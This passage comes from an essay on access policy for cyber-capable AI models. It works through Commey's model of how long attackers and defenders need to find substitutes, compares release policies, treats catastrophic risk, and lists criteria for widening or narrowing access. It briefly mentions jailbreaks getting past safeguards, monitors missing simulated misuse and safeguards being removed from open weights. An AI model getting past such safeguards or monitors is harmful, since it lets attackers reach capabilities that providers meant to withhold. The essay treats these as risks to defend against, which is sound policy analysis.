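The last row matters most for restricted access. The original calculation assumed that every legitimate user does equal good, but Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners because so many people rely on their software. If such organisations produce 40% of the benefit, restricted access becomes the best choice over a very wide range. But a few large companies can only partly stand in for everyone else. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for giving access to specialists in fields such as medical devices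 and industrial control systems. An attacker with that expertise could use Mythos to probe equipment that Anthropic's engineers don't know well enough to check.

### Who would have to wait

Commey formalizes the question of substitutes mathematically. Suppose a group would need 1/λ years on average to find a substitute for a model that the developer withholds. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, the probability that the group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model at once raises the group's expected capability after t years by this probability times the model's usefulness to the group.

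In one of Commey's examples, attackers would need five years on average to get the capability without the release, and defenders would need eight months. After a year, release has added about 82% of the model's full usefulness to the attackers and 22% to the defenders, a ratio of 3.7. If the waits were reversed, release would favour the defenders, and withholding the model to protect them would mostly hold them back.

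The full model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would not go looking for a substitute but would use a model that was easy to get. It compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
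| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

In this analysis, safeguards on an open model help because they deter some opportunistic misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of parameter combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter.

These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, and with a narrower range it fell to 7.7%. Open release does better here than in the simpler calculation partly because Commey's baseline gives controlled access only 18% of the defensive reach of open release. A programme that admitted 80% of defenders would look much better. Commey lists the main unmeasured quantities, including how long each group takes to find a substitute,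 how much harm opportunistic attackers would do, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

### When one misuse could be catastrophic

Averages are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose V is 100 and ordinary harm is 10 a month, so open access looks best. Suppose also that if every malicious user has access, there is a small chance each month of a catastrophe that causes 1,000,000 in harm.

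| Monthly chance of catastrophe | Average monthly harm, H | Best approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Open access |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | Open access |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | Accountable access |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | No release |

This is the only change so far that has moved the answer all the way from open access to no release. The answer depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, and a bad guess could go uncorrected for years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 each month, there would be an 89% chance of ten years passing without one, and a developer could take that record as proof that the model was safe.

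The calculation also lets enough small benefits outweigh a catastrophe, but better software doesn't make up for an epidemic that kills millions of people. For capabilities that could cause such a catastrophe, a developer or government could first set the highest risk it will accept, then compare only the approaches that stay within that limit. This favours tighter rules for the most dangerous work in biology than for most hacking, where serious harm is usually easier to contain.

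### Widening and narrowing access

An access model that suits a capability now may be wrong within months, because safeguards improve, attackers catch up and people discover new uses. Commey recommends that developers state in advance what would make them reconsider a decision, such as the release of new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, or evidence that people are removing safeguards. Running costs already differ widely between models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

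The table sets out what a provider of a hosted model might look for.

| Subject | Evidence for widening access | Evidence for narrowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outside tests show little gain over existing tools | New software or methods make the model much more dangerous |
| Safeguards | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to get past them | A jailbreak unlocks serious attacks |
| Screening | Reviewers catch most fake applicants in tests | Front companies get through, or approved users pass on access |
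| Monitoring | Monitors catch simulated misuse and find little real misuse | Monitors miss simulated misuse, or find a lot of the real kind |
| Repairs | Users have installed patches for most of the flaws the model can find | Attackers are exploiting such flaws faster than users can patch them |
| Substitutes | Attackers can already run an equal open model | An open model thought to be equal turns out to be much weaker |

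A low count of recorded misuse means little if the provider's monitors would have missed misuse, so the table includes simulated misuse. A single jailbreak is also weak evidence if it unlocks only what weaker models can already do, like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable.

The provider should apply these tests to each capability separately. It might let every customer use AI to find flaws but allow only verified testers to use it to write exploits. It can also widen access for one emergency. Commey suggests a mode for identified incident responders, limited to a single case, with secure logs and a later review. That could have helped Hugging Face without loosening the safeguards for anyone else.

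Wider access can produce better evidence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a larger programme of verified users lets more kinds of organisation report results that others can reproduce. For example, a provider that starts with 50 software companies learns little about how a hospital would use the model.

Defenders' head start should end when the repairs are done, not on a fixed date. Suppose defenders need two years on average to turn access into working protection, and attackers need three months to find a substitute. By Commey's formula, a given defender has an 11% chance of finishing first with a one-year head start, and extending the head start indefinitely barely raises that chance. If defenders also needed only three months, the chance would be about 50%. Paying people to write and install patches would therefore achieve far more than restricting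 the model for longer.

Open release should come last because it is the only way of widening access that the developer cannot undo, and delaying it usually sacrifices little benefit. Suppose again that V is 100 and the developer believes H is 10. Open access is then worth 90 a month and accountable access 79, so waiting six months before publishing loses 66. But if somebody finds a new way to misuse the model and H turns out to be 200, open access would do 100 of net harm a month, while accountable access would still do 60 of net good. Over two years, that difference adds up to 3,840. If six months of accountable access would reveal the problem, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such a surprise is above about 1.7%.

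For a capability that plainly adds almost no danger, the chance may be lower than that, and the developer can publish the model at once. Otherwise, the developer should first try to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could, let outside testers do the same, and publish only if the likely harm still looks small compared with the benefit. If another developer meanwhile releases an equally capable model that defenders can also use, the developer that waited has lost a few months and can then publish with little added harm.
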